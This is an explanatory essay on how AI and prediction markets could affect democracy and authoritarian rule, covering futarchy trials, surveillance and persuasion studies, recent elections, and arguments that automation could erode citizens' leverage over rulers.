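In 2025 Optimism, a blockchain network, compared the choices of a play-money market with those of a committee, its Grants Council. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* describes how each chose five projects to receive 100,000 of the network's tokens, aiming to increase the value of the assets that users deposited. After about three months that value had grown more for the market's choices, but Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* attributes the difference to one exceptional project,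 which the council had ranked just below its cutoff.

The market's forecasts were far too high. According to a comment on the preliminary findings, the predicted gain was about $239 million and the actual gain was about $31 million. Overestimating every project equally would not change their ranking. But if one project accounts for the whole difference between the two groups, the trial provides little evidence about whether markets choose better than committees.

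Other DAOs have limited the market's role. Velora's *PIP-72*, for example, proposed a non-binding pilot with $50,000 to support trading. Even the binding trials have had an easier task than a government would. Token holders mostly agree that they want the token's price or the network's deposits to rise, and they can see the results within months. Citizens disagree about what welfare means, and a policy's effects may take decades to appear.

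Prediction markets have grown enormously without gaining much influence over government. According to The Nation, people traded about $1.2 billion a month on them in early 2025 and over $20 billion in January 2026. That same month, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported that sports made up 81% of Kalshi's volume and that there was little sign the markets had changed society. Futarchy, or government by prediction markets, would be more likely to begin with officials consulting the markets for advice than with a new constitution. Robin Hanson, who proposed futarchy, suggests starting with companies, then agencies such as central banks, and only later national governments. An agency might first consult AI forecasts and market prices, then find it increasingly hard to justify departing from them.

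### Whether voters could end it

Futarchy passes part of the usual test for democracy, because voters could still elect and remove the representatives who define welfare. But they could not vote out the traders whose bets had defeated a popular policy.

Representatives could recover much of this power by changing the definition. If they wanted a road, they could add a large bonus to the index for building it, and traders would have to approve the road. Hanson suggests that courts could forbid such definitions, and says that at worst futarchy would revert to something like familiar democracy. The more strictly courts kept specific policies out of the index, the less voters could do to overrule the market.

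Futarchy's basic rule would be part of the constitution, which market-approved laws could not override, so abolishing futarchy would require an amendment. If voters or their representatives controlled amendments, futarchy would probably last only while most of them were satisfied with its results, though to replace it they would also have to rebuild the government's ability to choose policies itself. Futarchy would be much harder to remove if amendments needed the market's approval.

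Prediction markets would be unreliable for deciding whether to repeal futarchy. A country would be most likely to abolish futarchy in a crisis, so traders would expect low welfare after repeal even if repeal itself did good. They might also doubt that the next government would pay them. Suppose repeal would raise the welfare index from 100 to 103, but traders see a 10% chance that winning bets will go unpaid. If contracts pay $1 per index point, one that counts only after repeal is worth 90% of $103, or $92.70, compared with $100 for one that counts only if futarchy continues. Repeal would be rejected despite its benefits, and even a 3% chance of default would be enough to block it.

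Hanson's more technical design could avoid the payment problem. Traders would buy the contract with another asset that also paid out only after repeal, so a default would affect both sides of the trade equally. But the price would then reflect only the cases in which the new government honoured the bets, and those would probably be the most orderly repeals.

An unelected ruler could also adopt futarchy and define the welfare measure himself. The government would be non-democratic by any definition, and traders would look for policies that served his aims, which might include staying in power. But open markets could threaten him. In January 2026, traders gave Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, a 20% chance of losing power by the end of the month. Astral Codex Ten suggested that an Iranian official might stay loyal if the chance was 20% but defect if it was 40%. A ruler worried about such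 defections might ban the markets and rely on AI forecasts that only he could see.

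## Does AI help rulers who keep elections but make them unfair?

AI can make the usual methods of such rulers cheaper, but there is little evidence so far that it keeps them in power longer. More than a dozen competitive authoritarian regimes had lasted at least 15 years by 2010 without AI, according to Levitsky and Way, using friendly television stations, state money and tax inspectors. The strongest studies of AI and political control measure protests in China and opinions in Britain, and neither country has a regime of this kind.

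### Money, media and the law

Levitsky and Way trace the incumbents' advantage to uneven access to money, the media and the law. Taiwan's former ruling party, the Kuomintang, owned businesses worth $4.5 billion and outspent its opponents by more than 50 to 1. In Peru under Alberto Fujimori, the intelligence service paid private television stations up to $1.5 million a month to limit their coverage of opposition parties. In Ukraine, tax authorities routinely targeted businesses that financed the opposition.

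The Ukrainian method is an example of what they call "legal repression", in which the government enforces a law that may be valid, but only against its opponents. In Croatia, independent newspapers had faced more than 230 government-sponsored libel suits by 1997. Such harassment takes officials a lot of time, so rulers have mostly reserved it for editors, rival politicians and large donors.

AI could extend selective prosecution to ordinary opposition supporters. Suppose 50,000 people have given money to the opposition or attended its rallies, and 30% of them have made some mistake on a tax return. Inspectors who can examine 1,000 returns a year would need 50 years to check them all. Software that could read every return in a day would give the government a list of 15,000 people to prosecute or threaten. Each case might look proper on its own. An independent court could still compare the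 list with the treatment of government supporters, but many of these regimes have filled the courts with loyalists.

### Where these regimes can lose

*The Rise of Competitive Authoritarianism* (Levitsky and Way, 2002) describes several arenas in which the opposition can challenge, and sometimes remove, a government that keeps elections but makes them unfair. AI could help the ruler in each.

| Arena | What opponents can do there | What AI could add for the ruler |
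|---|---|---|
| Elections | Win, despite the unfair contest | Personal persuasion of voters, and better information about where support is weak |
| Legislature | Block bills or begin an impeachment | Surveillance of members who might change sides |
| Courts | Overturn decisions and free prisoners | Analysis of past rulings to find loyal judges, and faster searches for a legal pretext |
| Press | Expose abuses | Automatic censorship, and large amounts of friendly material |

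AI would probably help a ruler least in the courts and the legislature, where there are only a few hundred people to control and older methods already work. In 1996, for example, members of the Belarusian parliament tried to impeach President Alexander Lukashenko, and the constitutional court ended the process. Voters, protesters and readers are much harder to control because there are millions of them, and officials cannot watch or talk to each one.

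Those limits are part of the reason such regimes still hold competitive elections. *The New Competitive Authoritarianism* (2020), also by Levitsky and Way, argues that many autocrats lack the coercive and organisational capacity to end competition, and that the alternatives to multiparty elections lack legitimacy around the world. If AI gave them that capacity, some rulers might stop tolerating a serious opposition. The number of autocracies would stay the same, but voters could no longer vote the government out. AI would help less with legitimacy, since a ruler who cancelled elections would still have to justify it.

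A regime's capacity also includes the loyalty of its party and officials. In the 35 regimes that Levitsky and Way studied, those with close ties to the West democratised. Among the rest, rulers with a cohesive party and state stayed in power, while others tended to fall, though democracy rarely followed. Surveillance cameras do not make a divided party cohesive, but whether AI could replace disloyal officials is a separate question.

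### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that AI helps an autocracy control its citizens. The paper combines records of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly three million government contracts, and looks for purchases of facial recognition by the police and other public security agencies.

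Unrest led police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something varies), police AI contracts rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer police, and a larger share of the recruits had desk jobs.

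Testing whether the technology reduced unrest was harder, because the police bought it where they expected trouble. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain help predict whether it will also break out in a given prefecture. The researchers tested whether weather that favoured unrest had a smaller effect where the police already owned more AI.

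Police AI weakened the effect of weather on unrest. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest increased unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more AI, the increase was 0.69, about a quarter less. Cameras alone made no difference, but AI and cameras together cut the effect of the weather by at least half. AI that other public bodies bought had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that better government in prefectures with more police AI explains the result.

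The result is persuasive but not very precise. In two of the four versions of the main estimate, the effect of police AI is significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than researchers usually use. The records of unrest come from news reports, which censorship could distort. Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors have generally left local unrest alone, and they found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity.

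This evidence does not measure how long a regime lasts. The Chinese Communist Party ruled throughout the period, so the data contain no change of regime. Beraja and colleagues also do not claim that AI is the main source of China's stability. The party had survived for decades before it had facial recognition, and a protest over unpaid wages may not threaten it.

The two-state model gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Suppose facial recognition prevented a quarter of the democratisations that begin with unrest, which is a generous reading of the Chinese result. Suppose also that a fifth of all democratisations begin that way, which is roughly the share of forced exits in Svolik's data that involved an uprising or public pressure. Then *b* would fall from 3% to 2.85% a year, and the average non-democratic spell would lengthen from 33 years to 35. If every democratisation began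 with unrest, *b* would fall to 2.25% and the average spell would be 44 years. Either change would matter to people living under these governments, but neither would make non-democratic rule close to permanent.

Facial recognition does not prevent every large demonstration. In November 2022, crowds in several heavily monitored Chinese cities protested against pandemic lockdowns. The government dropped most of its restrictions within weeks, and the Communist Party remained in power.

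Competitive authoritarian governments can import this technology instead of developing it themselves. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese firms produced about 49% more software within two years of their first police contract in an area with recent unrest, and that such contracts tripled the likelihood that a firm would start exporting. The new software included both government and commercial products. They call the possible result an "AI-tocracy", in which spending on repression funds innovation that strengthens the regime.

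### From metro payments to arrests

A government can use an apparently harmless system against its opponents. Moscow's metro introduced Sfera, a facial recognition system, to make paying fares easier. By 2022 the authorities had used it to detain 141 residents for protesting, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026). Many past protesters also reported being arrested ahead of major holidays, before any demonstration had begun.

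Arrests like these could weaken an opposition without making the government look especially violent, because police do not have to disperse a crowd if they can stop its most committed members from arriving. The arrests could also deter other people, who no longer expect to be anonymous in a crowd.

Sania and colleagues compared Sfera with five other systems, in China, Israel, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. Several features appeared in both democracies and autocracies, including police access to data collected for other purposes, gaps in regulation and human checks that users could ignore. The researchers had expected the problems to differ by kind of regime. The systems did not have to be especially advanced. In Xinjiang, cameras with sophisticated image recognition supplied data to a policing platform that used simple rules to select people for detention.

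This suggests that legal limits and access to data may matter more to a ruler than having the newest model. But the comparison cannot establish how often such systems make a government more authoritarian or how long they keep it in power. It covers six systems chosen because they had enough public documentation in English, and it examines features that enable authoritarian practices, leaving those that might restrain them for future work. One of its cases suggests how much restraints can matter. Amsterdam abandoned its welfare fraud system, SlimmeCheck, after audits found that it was biased.

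### Persuading voters

AI might also help a ruler win more votes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

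| Human persuaders | How much further AI moved opinion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 points |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group.

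Much of the AI's advantage came from the amount of information it could supply. Its average reply was 294 words long and began in less than a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children, so it could influence what people did as well as what they said.

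The effect would probably be smaller in a real campaign than in this experiment. Participants had agreed to a conversation, whereas many voters would close the window. Participants also gave their second rating immediately afterwards, and nobody argued the other side. The policies were separate from the question of which party to support, and a voter might change her mind about a tax but still want a corrupt government out.

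Suppose a ruling party's chatbot talks to 20% of voters and persuades 5% of them to switch from the opposition. That moves 1% of all votes and improves the party's margin by two percentage points, which could decide a close election but not prevent a landslide defeat. If the opposition has an equally persuasive chatbot with the same reach, the two effects roughly cancel out.

Competitive authoritarian rulers try to prevent the opposition from reaching as many voters as they do. They could block foreign chatbots, order local companies to follow the official line, or harass anyone who supplied the opposition with AI tools. AI persuasion is therefore most useful to an incumbent who already controls the media, and would be less useful where voters can choose among several assistants that the government does not control.

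Fake images have so far been easier to find than evidence of their effects. In *Artificial intelligence and democracy*, Panagopoulou (2025) notes that both sides spread them during the 2024 US presidential election. Donald Trump reposted a false endorsement from the singer Taylor Swift, while Democrats shared fake pictures of Trump being arrested. Panagopoulou considers AI's role in that campaign major but does not estimate how many votes it changed.

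### What a frightened population teaches a machine

Censorship and surveillance make it harder for the ruler to learn what citizens think, because people who fear punishment hide their views. Suppose 40% of citizens oppose the government but only a quarter of those opponents admit it. A model that learns from public statements will estimate the opposition at 10%. Suppose opposition then grows to 60%, but fear also grows and only one opponent in six admits it. The estimate will still be 10%, and the ruler will not see the change until people stop being afraid.

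The political scientist Eddie Yang used Chinese censorship data to test how well AI identifies posts to censor. He found that AI was less accurate when there had been more censorship and repression before, because its training data contained less information about what people really thought. Its accuracy fell further in crises, when people became more willing to express their views. Adding more data from the same censored environment did not easily solve the problem.

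Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued more broadly in a 2022 *Foreign Affairs* essay that autocrats may be tempted to use machine learning as a substitute for the elections, free press and open debate that democracies use to correct leaders' mistakes. But autocrats' policies help create the data from which the system learns, so it can confirm the assumptions behind those policies. The three writers worry that this would make dictators more dangerous, though such dictators could still stay in power for a long time.

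Suppose dissent is equally common in two districts, but the police suspect the first and send 60% of their patrols there. That district will produce about 60% of the recorded dissent. An algorithm that assigns patrols in proportion to the records will keep the same split every year. One that concentrates patrols in the district with the most recorded dissent will make the error larger. In either case, the ruler may fail to notice a movement growing in the second district.

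These arguments are stronger against AI that predicts people's loyalty than against AI that identifies them. A camera in the Moscow metro can recognise a protester whatever she has written online. Governments can also study behaviour that is harder to fake, such as people's movements and payments, though cautious citizens may learn to change that too. Yang himself found that censors could improve their systems by training them on material from freer societies, so an autocracy might benefit from open debate in other countries while suppressing it at home.

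Competitive authoritarian rulers can also get honest information from secret ballots and at least some critical newspapers, so they should be less ignorant than the rulers of closed autocracies. But the same elections can remove them from office. If they harass the opposition enough to make sure they win, they learn less from the result about what voters want.

### When the opposition uses AI

Opposition movements can use many of the same tools, and often turn to them because the government has denied them the ordinary ones. In December 2023, Pakistan's imprisoned former prime minister, Imran Khan, addressed an online rally through an AI copy of his voice, which delivered a speech based on notes he had passed to his lawyers. In the election two months later, candidates backed by his party won more seats than any other group, even though they had to stand as independents. Other parties formed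 the government, and Khan stayed in prison.

In Venezuela, journalists used AI presenters to report on the crackdown after the disputed presidential election of July 2024, so that no reporter had to appear on camera. Opposition volunteers had already collected and published tally sheets from most of the country's voting machines, and the sheets indicated that their candidate had won easily. President Nicolás Maduro still began another term in January 2025.

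In both countries, technology helped the opposition reach the public but gave it no control over courts, soldiers or election officials. Beraja and colleagues cite research finding that social media has supported protest movements in many settings, and AI could do the same by translating, editing and organising for groups with little money. It would probably help most where votes still decide who governs, because persuading more voters is not enough if the ruler can ignore the count.

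### Hungary's test

Hungary's April 2026 election is the clearest recent evidence that voters can still remove a long-established competitive authoritarian government. Levitsky and Way had used the country as a typical example of the new form of competitive authoritarianism. Viktor Orbán had 16 years to build his advantages. Friendly owners controlled much of the media, and hundreds of outlets joined a single pro-government foundation in 2018. His party had also rewritten the electoral rules, which gave it two-thirds of the seats in 2014 for about 45% of the vote.

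The government had used AI as well. In March 2025, parliament passed a law that allowed the police to ban Pride marches and identify participants with facial recognition. People who attended a banned march risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. In June, well over 100,000 people marched in Budapest anyway, and the ban may even have made the crowd larger. The police later announced that they would not punish the participants.

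This result differs from the Chinese one partly because Hungarian marchers risked a fine, not years in prison, and had the support of Budapest's opposition mayor. Each additional marcher also made it less practical to punish everyone. Police can use facial recognition to identify who took part, but the government still has to be willing to punish them, and fining 100,000 people would put it at serious risk of losing the election a year later.

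Orbán's side also used AI to attack his opponent, Péter Magyar. In October 2025, Orbán's political director posted an AI-generated video in which Magyar appeared to announce pension cuts. Magyar said he would file a criminal complaint. His party, Tisza, won despite such videos and the government's control of older media, but the videos may still have reduced its margin.

Several things that had little to do with AI probably mattered more. Magyar was a former insider who united most of the opposition behind one party, and Hungarians were unhappy with corruption and the economy. Pollsters close to the government showed Fidesz, Orbán's party, in front, but independent pollsters had shown Tisza ahead for months, so accurate information was available. The electoral system then gave its large seat bonus to Tisza instead of Fidesz.

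Hungary also belongs to the European Union, depends on trade with its neighbours and receives EU money. These ties did not stop Orbán from making the election unfair, but they may have made it riskier to cancel an election or reject the result. The case therefore gives less reason for optimism about countries where a defeated ruler can count on the army or a powerful foreign ally. It is also only one election, and a more capable AI system might have helped Orbán more.

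### The dispute over the United States

Scholars disagree about whether the United States has become competitive authoritarian during Trump's second term. Levitsky, Way and Daniel Ziblatt argued in the *New York Times* in May 2025 that it had. Their test was whether citizens suffer consequences for opposing the government. They pointed to official action against law firms, universities, news organisations and donors, some of which had begun to change their behaviour to avoid trouble.

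Others think this judgement is mistaken or premature. The political scientist James Campbell told NPR in April 2025 that Trump was using legitimate presidential powers to address long-standing problems. Kurt Weyland argued in his 2024 book, *Democracy's Resilience to Populism's Threat*, that populist leaders destroy democracy only where institutions are weak and unusual circumstances, such as a severe crisis that the leader can solve, bring them overwhelming support. He considered American institutions strong enough to resist. Weyland wrote before Trump returned to office, so the second term tests his theory. V-Dem takes an intermediate view. It still classed the United States as a democracy at the end of 2025, but no longer as a liberal one.

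The same events can support either side. In 2025 the Justice Department charged two prominent critics of the president, former FBI director James Comey and New York attorney general Letitia James. A judge dismissed both cases that November because the prosecutor's appointment was unlawful. One side sees the charges as legal repression, while the other says the dismissals show that the courts can still prevent it.

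Democrats won the elections for governor in Virginia and New Jersey in November 2025, but this does not settle the question either, because oppositions also win elections under competitive authoritarianism. Levitsky and Way's definition also requires that the opposition be seriously handicapped, and the critics have the better case on that point as long as the Democrats can raise money, campaign freely and win. Levitsky and his co-authors have the better case that officials have used state power to punish opponents. If donors and lawyers now avoid the opposition out of fear, the handicap may be growing even though election results do not yet show it.

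AI has played a fairly small part in the actions at the centre of this dispute. Officials did not need it to withhold a university's grants or issue an order against a law firm. It is more relevant to the surveillance of foreigners. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department planned to use AI to search student visa holders' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas. Such a programme could discourage legal political speech among visa holders, who cannot vote but can protest.

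Flock Safety, a private company, has licence plate cameras in more than 6,000 American cities. Sania and colleagues describe informal sharing arrangements that let federal agencies get around state restrictions on the data. Police have to record a reason for each search, but the reasons are often too vague for an audit to detect misuse. A government might already have the data to find out who had driven to an opposition meeting. Its opponents would have to rely on courts, local officials and the company to stop such a search, even though it would leave almost no evidence of its purpose.

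## Would rulers still need citizens, officials and soldiers?

A ruler who tilts elections still needs people to do the country's work, pay its taxes and enforce his orders, and anyone who can refuse has some power over him. Highly capable AI could remove that power by replacing workers who might strike and soldiers who might mutiny. That would be a deeper change than cheaper propaganda or better surveillance, but it is also more speculative, because no government can yet run a country or an army without large numbers of people.

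### Why elites concede the vote

Robinson and Acemoglu, who proposed the idea of the "narrow corridor", also have an influential theory of why elites give up power. *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2005) describes politics as a conflict between a small elite, usually the rich, and a poorer majority. The majority wants democracy because it could then vote to tax the rich, and the elite resists for the same reason. When citizens become organised enough to threaten a revolution, the elite can crush them, promise them better treatment or give them the vote.

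Promises are the elite's cheapest response to a threatened revolution, but citizens may not believe them. Suppose citizens will call off a revolution only if they expect to receive at least 10% of the elite's income in an average year. The elite promises 15% every year, but citizens can organise well enough to threaten it in only one year in five, and it would have no reason to pay in the other four. Citizens would therefore expect an average of only 3% and reject the promise. Under democracy they could vote for the 15% every year, so the elite can make its promise believable by giving them the vote. If citizens could threaten the elite in four years out of five, they would expect an average of 12% and might accept the promise without the vote.

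Small concessions can also backfire. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *Democratization or Repression?* (1999) that citizens may take them as a sign of weakness and demand more, which pushes the elite towards either repression or full democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson expect more repression where inequality is greater, because the rich then have more to lose from democracy.

Once promises have failed, the elite compares what it would lose under democracy with what it would lose by using repression. Repression involves paying soldiers, losing production and risking defeat. The figures below are illustrative.

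| Situation | Cost of repression, as a share of elite income | Cost of democracy, as a share of elite income | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 30% | 15% | Concede democracy |
| Machines make repression cheaper | 5% | 15% | Repress |
| Unemployed voters demand more | 30% | 40% | Repress |
| Both changes happen | 5% | 40% | Repress |

Either change alone would reverse the decision in this example, so a ruler would not need a fully automated economy. Machines that could control crowds might be enough, even while most people still had jobs.

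South Africa under apartheid fits the theory well. An uprising in Soweto in 1976 left 575 people dead, and the white government answered later unrest with limited concessions, including a 1984 constitution that gave Indian and Coloured South Africans their own chambers of parliament but kept a white majority. The unrest grew. In 1985 there were 390 strikes involving 240,000 workers, and investors were taking their money out of the country. Prominent white businessmen began meeting the African National Congress, which won the country's first election with universal suffrage in 1994. The strikes hurt because white-owned companies needed Black workers. Owners of fully automated mines and factories would have had much less reason to negotiate.

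### Is democracy a passing phase?

In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) applied this theory to AI after reviewing the historical record. States have existed for about 5,000 years, and nearly all were dictatorships until the last two centuries. Trends that have lasted two centuries often reverse. Democracy in ancient Greece faded after a few centuries, and witch-hunting spread across early modern Europe and then vanished. Other trends, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, have lasted much longer.

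Garfinkel explains why industrialisation may have helped democracy. Voters can divide a landed estate more easily than a car factory, and a manufacturer can threaten to build the next factory elsewhere, so industrial elites had less to fear from elections than landowners did. They also benefited from public schools, because they needed educated workers. Refusing reform also became more dangerous, because crowds could gather more easily in cities, governments relied on mass armies, and unrest in one place could disrupt a long supply chain.

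Automation could undo most of this. Strikes and resistance to conscription would lose their force if machines did the work and the fighting, and machines might also suppress protests. Elites would also have more to lose from elections, because a large population living on welfare might demand a much bigger share of wealth that its owners had not obviously earned. Garfinkel therefore suggests that democracy may flourish only in a "valley" between industrialisation and widespread automation.

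He put the chance at about four in five that a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies 1,000 years from now, assuming people and states still exist. A rule of thumb from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott gives a similar figure. If the present is a random moment in a trend's life, a trend that has lasted 200 years has a 17% chance (200 in 1,200) of lasting another 1,000. It has a 67% chance of lasting another century, so even a pessimist about the next millennium could expect democracy to survive this century.

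One reader objected that Garfinkel had given examples of trends that reversed but had not counted how many did not. The reader thought an estimate closer to 50% would be safer until somebody made that count. Garfinkel welcomed the idea of a database of historical trends.

Comparing today's democracies with earlier democracies gives a much more optimistic answer than comparing them with ancient states. In *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023), Treisman found that the share of countries that are democracies was still close to its all-time high. He attributed much of the recent decline to the low incomes and young institutions of many newer democracies. In an earlier draft, *Is democracy in danger?* (2021), he estimated that democracy was far less likely to break down in the United States than it had been in any democracy that failed.

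Neither comparison is a good guide to a world without work. Ancient kingdoms did not have large educated populations, and every rich democracy so far has depended on human workers. Garfinkel's economic argument is therefore more useful than his historical one, but it depends on a disputed theory. *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* itself acknowledges that its theory explains why men gained the vote better than why women did, since in most of Europe women gained it later, as ideas about their role changed. Pinochet and Marcos called votes they expected to win; they had not decided that democracy would harm them less than repression. If beliefs and mistakes explain much of democracy's spread, democracy might outlast the economic conditions that helped produce it.

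### When a strike stops hurting

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, said in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that a person's labour is an unusual source of power because nobody else can take it. A government can lock up an electrician, but it does not acquire her skills. Hadshar expects AI eventually to do all or most human work, which would leave ordinary people with little to withhold.

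Suppose human workers produce 60% of a country's output and a quarter of them go on strike. If their contribution disappears, output falls by 15%. If humans produced only 10% of output, the same strike would reduce it by only 2.5%, and a ruler could probably wait for the strike to end.

Some workers can disrupt far more of the economy than they produce. If machines did everything except repair the power grid, a strike by a few thousand engineers could stop the entire economy. Partial automation could therefore shift power from everyone else to the people whom machines could not yet replace. The government might buy the engineers' loyalty with high salaries, as it might buy a general's, so their power would not necessarily protect other citizens.

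Taxes and military service have given citizens similar leverage. The forum post *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* argues that the period since industrialisation has been unusual because states needed so many people to cooperate. In its view, AI endangers democracy more by reducing this need than by spreading disinformation. It acknowledges that heavy investment in AI does not show that workers are already economically irrelevant.

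### A tail risk and a slow decline

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho considers the worst outcome that could follow from the loss of leverage. He calls it a tail risk, meaning that it may be unlikely but would be catastrophic. He also thinks AI might create great abundance and freedom.

Carvalho argues that even very unequal societies have depended on cooperation between classes. A feudal lord protected his peasants partly because he could not grow his own food. An owner of highly capable robots would have no such reason to care about anyone. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars and pays wages and taxes. With advanced robots, it could convert the factory to make machines that farmed its land, built its houses and served its meals. It would need no employees or customers, and the state would find it hard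 to tax goods that nobody sold.

The rich would then gain nothing from public schools or hospitals. Carvalho doubts that sympathy would be enough to preserve these services, because the rich could live almost entirely apart from other people. In the extreme case, they might leave everyone else to die.

The self-sufficient estate is the least convincing part of this scenario. Advanced robots need chips, and Carvalho notes that one Taiwanese company makes 92% of the world's most advanced processors. A family that had to buy chips, metals and energy would still depend on other people, and the state could tax those purchases. Carvalho also considers a closed group of wealthy owners who trade with one another, which seems more plausible.

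He also considers what would happen if AGI became cheap enough for anyone to run. The leading AI companies would lose much of their power, and every country could have its own systems. But owners could still replace workers, so cheap AI would not restore the old dependence between classes. Provided citizens had enough land and energy to use it, it might make them less dependent on the rich.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and his co-authors describe a slower route that requires no hostile elite. They argue that many small advances in AI could erode people's influence over the economy, government and other parts of society. Each step, such as automating a benefits office, might be sensible, but together the steps could gradually reduce institutions' need to respond to people. The researchers consider this a possible existential catastrophe and expect that preventing it would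 require substantial research, regulation and international coordination.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios generally combine uninterrupted technological progress with a steady loss of human power. That combination may not hold, because mass unemployment could lead voters to elect a government that restricts automation while voters still have the power to do so. A gradual decline gives people more time to react than a coup would, but no obvious moment to resist.

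Elections could continue throughout, and Hadshar does not expect a country like the United States to abolish them. In her example, parties use biased AI systems to choose candidates acceptable to the technology companies, and those candidates compete to offer unemployed voters the most generous payments. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. The country would remain a democracy, though one with serious problems, if voters could still elect someone who threatened the oligarchs. If the selection process excluded all such candidates, voters could replace the president but could not remove the oligarchs from power.

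### What oil states suggest

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the loss of incentives to invest in people the "intelligence curse". The name comes from the "resource curse", the theory that income from oil or minerals allows governments to neglect their citizens. A government that lives on oil revenue has much less reason to educate workers than one that taxes their wages. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine suggest that a similar dependence on taxes from AI companies would be a sign that the curse was beginning.

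Ross (2015) reviewed research on oil and politics and found robust evidence that petroleum tends to make authoritarian regimes more durable, increase some kinds of corruption and help trigger civil conflict. In the two-state model, greater durability would lower *b*, the rate at which non-democracies become democracies, without necessarily raising *a*.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the theory in 2011. They followed countries over long periods, because comparing oil-rich countries with others can mislead if a country might have been autocratic before anyone found oil there. They found no general tendency for dependence on oil or minerals to promote dictatorship. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner add that scholars have defined the curse in several, sometimes inconsistent, ways. For instance, evidence that oil prolongs autocracies does not show that it creates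 them.

The disagreement may partly reflect who receives the oil revenue. Most oil-exporting countries nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s, which greatly increased the government's share. In countries where oil production peaked and then declined, the average democracy score rose by about nine percentage points relative to its trend over the 15 years after the peak, mainly where the peak came after 1980. If state control of the revenue matters this much, private AI profits would free a government from depending on its citizens only if it could tax or seize those profits. A government that could do neither might become dependent on the AI companies instead.

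Even where the resource curse is real, its effect may be modest. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* concluded that Russia would probably be somewhat more democratic without oil and gas, but that changes in its income from them explained very little of the change in its political system since 1985.

Oil states also differ greatly in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both autocracies with similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 a year. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that such differences arise partly because rulers who face a credible threat of revolt spend more on welfare. If AI also removed that threat, rulers would have less reason to spend on welfare.

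Norway gives more grounds for hope. It already had a stable democracy and a capable civil service when it discovered oil, and it now has a public investment fund worth over $300,000 per person. Many of the leading AI companies are in the United States, another country that was democratic before the new wealth arrived. But Norway still needed its citizens to work in the rest of the economy and to serve as police and soldiers. AGI could do all of that work, so it might weaken democracy even in a country that had resisted the resource curse.

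### Rich enough to share

AI might make elites so rich that sharing would take very little of their income. Suppose their income is 100 units, and democracy would cost them 15 and repression 5. If AI multiplies their income by 20 while both costs stay the same, democracy would cost 0.75% of their income and repression 0.25%. Repression would still be cheaper, but the saving would have shrunk from 10% of their income to 0.5%, which many people would give up to avoid shooting at a crowd.

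Voters might not settle for the same 15 units, though. If they demanded 40% of the larger income, democracy would cost the elite 800 units, giving it a strong reason to resist. Abundance also makes it easier to buy off the public without giving it any power. A ruler could provide everyone with a comfortable income and still ban opposition parties.

Broad ownership of AI would give citizens a stronger position than welfare payments would. If most people owned shares in the companies or robots that produced the country's wealth, the government would still depend on taxing them, and no small group would hold all the money available for politics. But shares, unlike labour, are easy to seize, because their owners rely on courts to recognise their property and on police to enforce the courts' decisions. Broad ownership would therefore protect democracy best where the law still constrained the government,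 and it could fail if a ruler gained control of the police.

### The people who can depose a ruler

Most autocrats are in more immediate danger from their own officials and officers than from citizens. These insiders removed about two-thirds of the ousted rulers in Svolik's data. A ruler needs others to arrest the people who plot against him, and they could arrest him instead. To keep them loyal, he has to share money, offices or influence over policy.

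Suppose ten commanders together have enough soldiers to overthrow a ruler. A rival offers each of them 5% of the state's revenue to join a coup that has a 50% chance of success, and they get nothing if it fails. Joining is worth an average of 2.5% of revenue to each commander. To keep all ten loyal, the ruler has to pay each of them at least that much, which comes to at least 25% of revenue in total.

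Machines then replace eight of the ten commanders. If a coup by the remaining two had only a 10% chance of success, the ruler could keep both loyal for a total of 1% of revenue. But if those two controlled the machines, a coup might have a 90% chance of success, and their loyalty would cost 9% of revenue. Each would then cost almost twice as much as a commander did before. Replacing soldiers therefore frees a ruler from sharing power only if no one else can redirect the machines.

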